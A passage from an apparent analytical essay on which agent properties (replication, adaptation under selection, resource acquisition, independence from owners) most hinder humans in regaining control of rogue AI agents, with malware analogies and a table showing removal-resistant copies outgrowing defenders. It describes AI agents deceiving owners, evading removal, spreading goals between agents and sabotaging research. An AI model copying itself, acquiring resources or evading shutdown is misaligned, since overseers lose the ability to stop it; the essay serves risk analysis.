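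However, exact copies share the same weaknesses, so a method for recognising or stopping one works on all of them, as the defenders found with Conficker's list of addresses. Large numbers of identical copies are also easier to notice than one, and they give investigators more material to study. Replication still makes an agent hard to remove completely, and what defenders learn from one copy is less useful against the others if the copies change.

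### The case for adaptation

Of the four properties, only adaptation under selection makes agents much harder to predict. It can also undo corrections, because copies that escape a correction leave more descendants than copies that don't. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that selection can push a population past a safety limit even when no individual agent changes.

This can mislead defenders. Suppose 1,000 copies double every three days if left alone. Defenders remove 30% of the ordinary copies each day, but ten copies have an inherited difference that cuts their removal rate to 10%.

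| Day | Ordinary copies | Hard-to-remove copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 282 | 35 | 317 |
| 18 | 103 | 96 | 199 |
| 30 | 23 | 434 | 457 |
| 37 | 9 | 1,046 | 1,055 |

The defenders seem to be winning for more than two weeks, but by day 37 the population is larger than when they started, and nearly all of it resists their method. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that viruses evolve past immune defences in the same way.

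Mirai went through something similar, though people wrote the changes. After its makers released its source code in September 2016, other operators produced dozens of variants that competed for the same devices. Some were better at avoiding detection or could infect new types of device. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 separate groups of control servers, so a countermeasure against one operator did little to stop the others.

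Adaptation is hard to rank first because it needs a population to work on. Exact copying produces no variation, and testing changes takes time. If people still control the copying, as in a laboratory, they can stop the evolution by stopping the experiment. Once the copying is out of their hands, they have already lost control through replication, and adaptation makes it harder to regain. An agent that can edit its own files may also get around a defence within a single generation, without selection.

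### The case for neither

Lifelike properties may be mostly tools, and how hard an agent is to control may depend on how well it can use them and for what purpose. For example, a single agent that plans better than its owners and aims to deceive them is harder to control than 100 copies of an agent that all stop when asked, even if the single agent has never copied itself.

Vermeer's worst case fits this view. The AI in it is dangerous partly because it can spread, but also because it is closely integrated with important systems, can function without human maintainers, and has goals that lead it to threaten people on a large scale.

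People could lose control of AI even if no agent is hostile, escapes, copies itself or resists them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI deliberately works against people, from accidental loss of control. Examples of the accidental kind include a society that depends on AI so heavily that it can't agree to switch the AI off, and groups of agents that interact too fast for anyone to intervene.

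Unwanted behaviour can also spread between agents that do not reproduce. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models this as an epidemic, in which text from one agent changes another's behaviour but not its weights. In the simplest case, a large cascade is possible if each rogue agent converts more than one other agent before it recovers or is contained. An agent that converts three others a day and stays rogue for half a day converts 1.5, which is above that threshold. OpenAI's agents came close to this pattern when they adopted goals from one another on their message board.

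Evaluators' priorities are consistent with this view but don't prove it. For September to November 2025, METR listed three areas of work: assessing the risk of loss of control across the industry, measuring capabilities in autonomy and the automation of AI research, and monitoring agents. Its summaries of these areas don't mention replication.

General capability is a poor guide to whether people can undo a loss of control. Conficker had no intelligence, yet it was still on nearly a million machines after six years. The Toronto worm ran on a small open-weight model. Goals are also hard to observe, as the disputes over shutdown experiments show, whereas an investigator can check for an unauthorised server or a second running copy. Capability and goals largely determine how much harm an agent will try to do and how well it will succeed, but the four properties have more effect on whether people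 can stop it afterwards.

### Independence from the owner

The difference between harmless cases, such as sub-agents on the owner's account, and dangerous ones, such as copies on unknown servers, often depends on whose resources the agent uses. Resource acquisition alone greatly weakens only one means of control, but it makes replication and self-maintenance much more dangerous. A single agent that pays for its own server is independent of its owner, but one hosting company can still switch it off. Acquisition and replication together are the hardest pair to control, because the owner can no longer shut the agent down and no one else can shut down every copy.

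Every agent depends on people in some way. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to function on a global scale: data centres, networks, power, production and autonomous robots. Every rented or stolen machine also belongs to somebody who could unplug it. But the owner may not know that the agent is there, and the people looking for it may not know where to look. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need in shaping the international response.

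Independence also fails to explain some serious cases. An agent inside an AI company could sabotage research while using only the computing power its owner gave it. A criminal might pay all of a worm's running costs and be able to stop it at any time, but the worm would still harm its victims. In Gruetzemacher's accidental cases, the owners can still shut the systems down, but doing so would cut off services that people can't do without.
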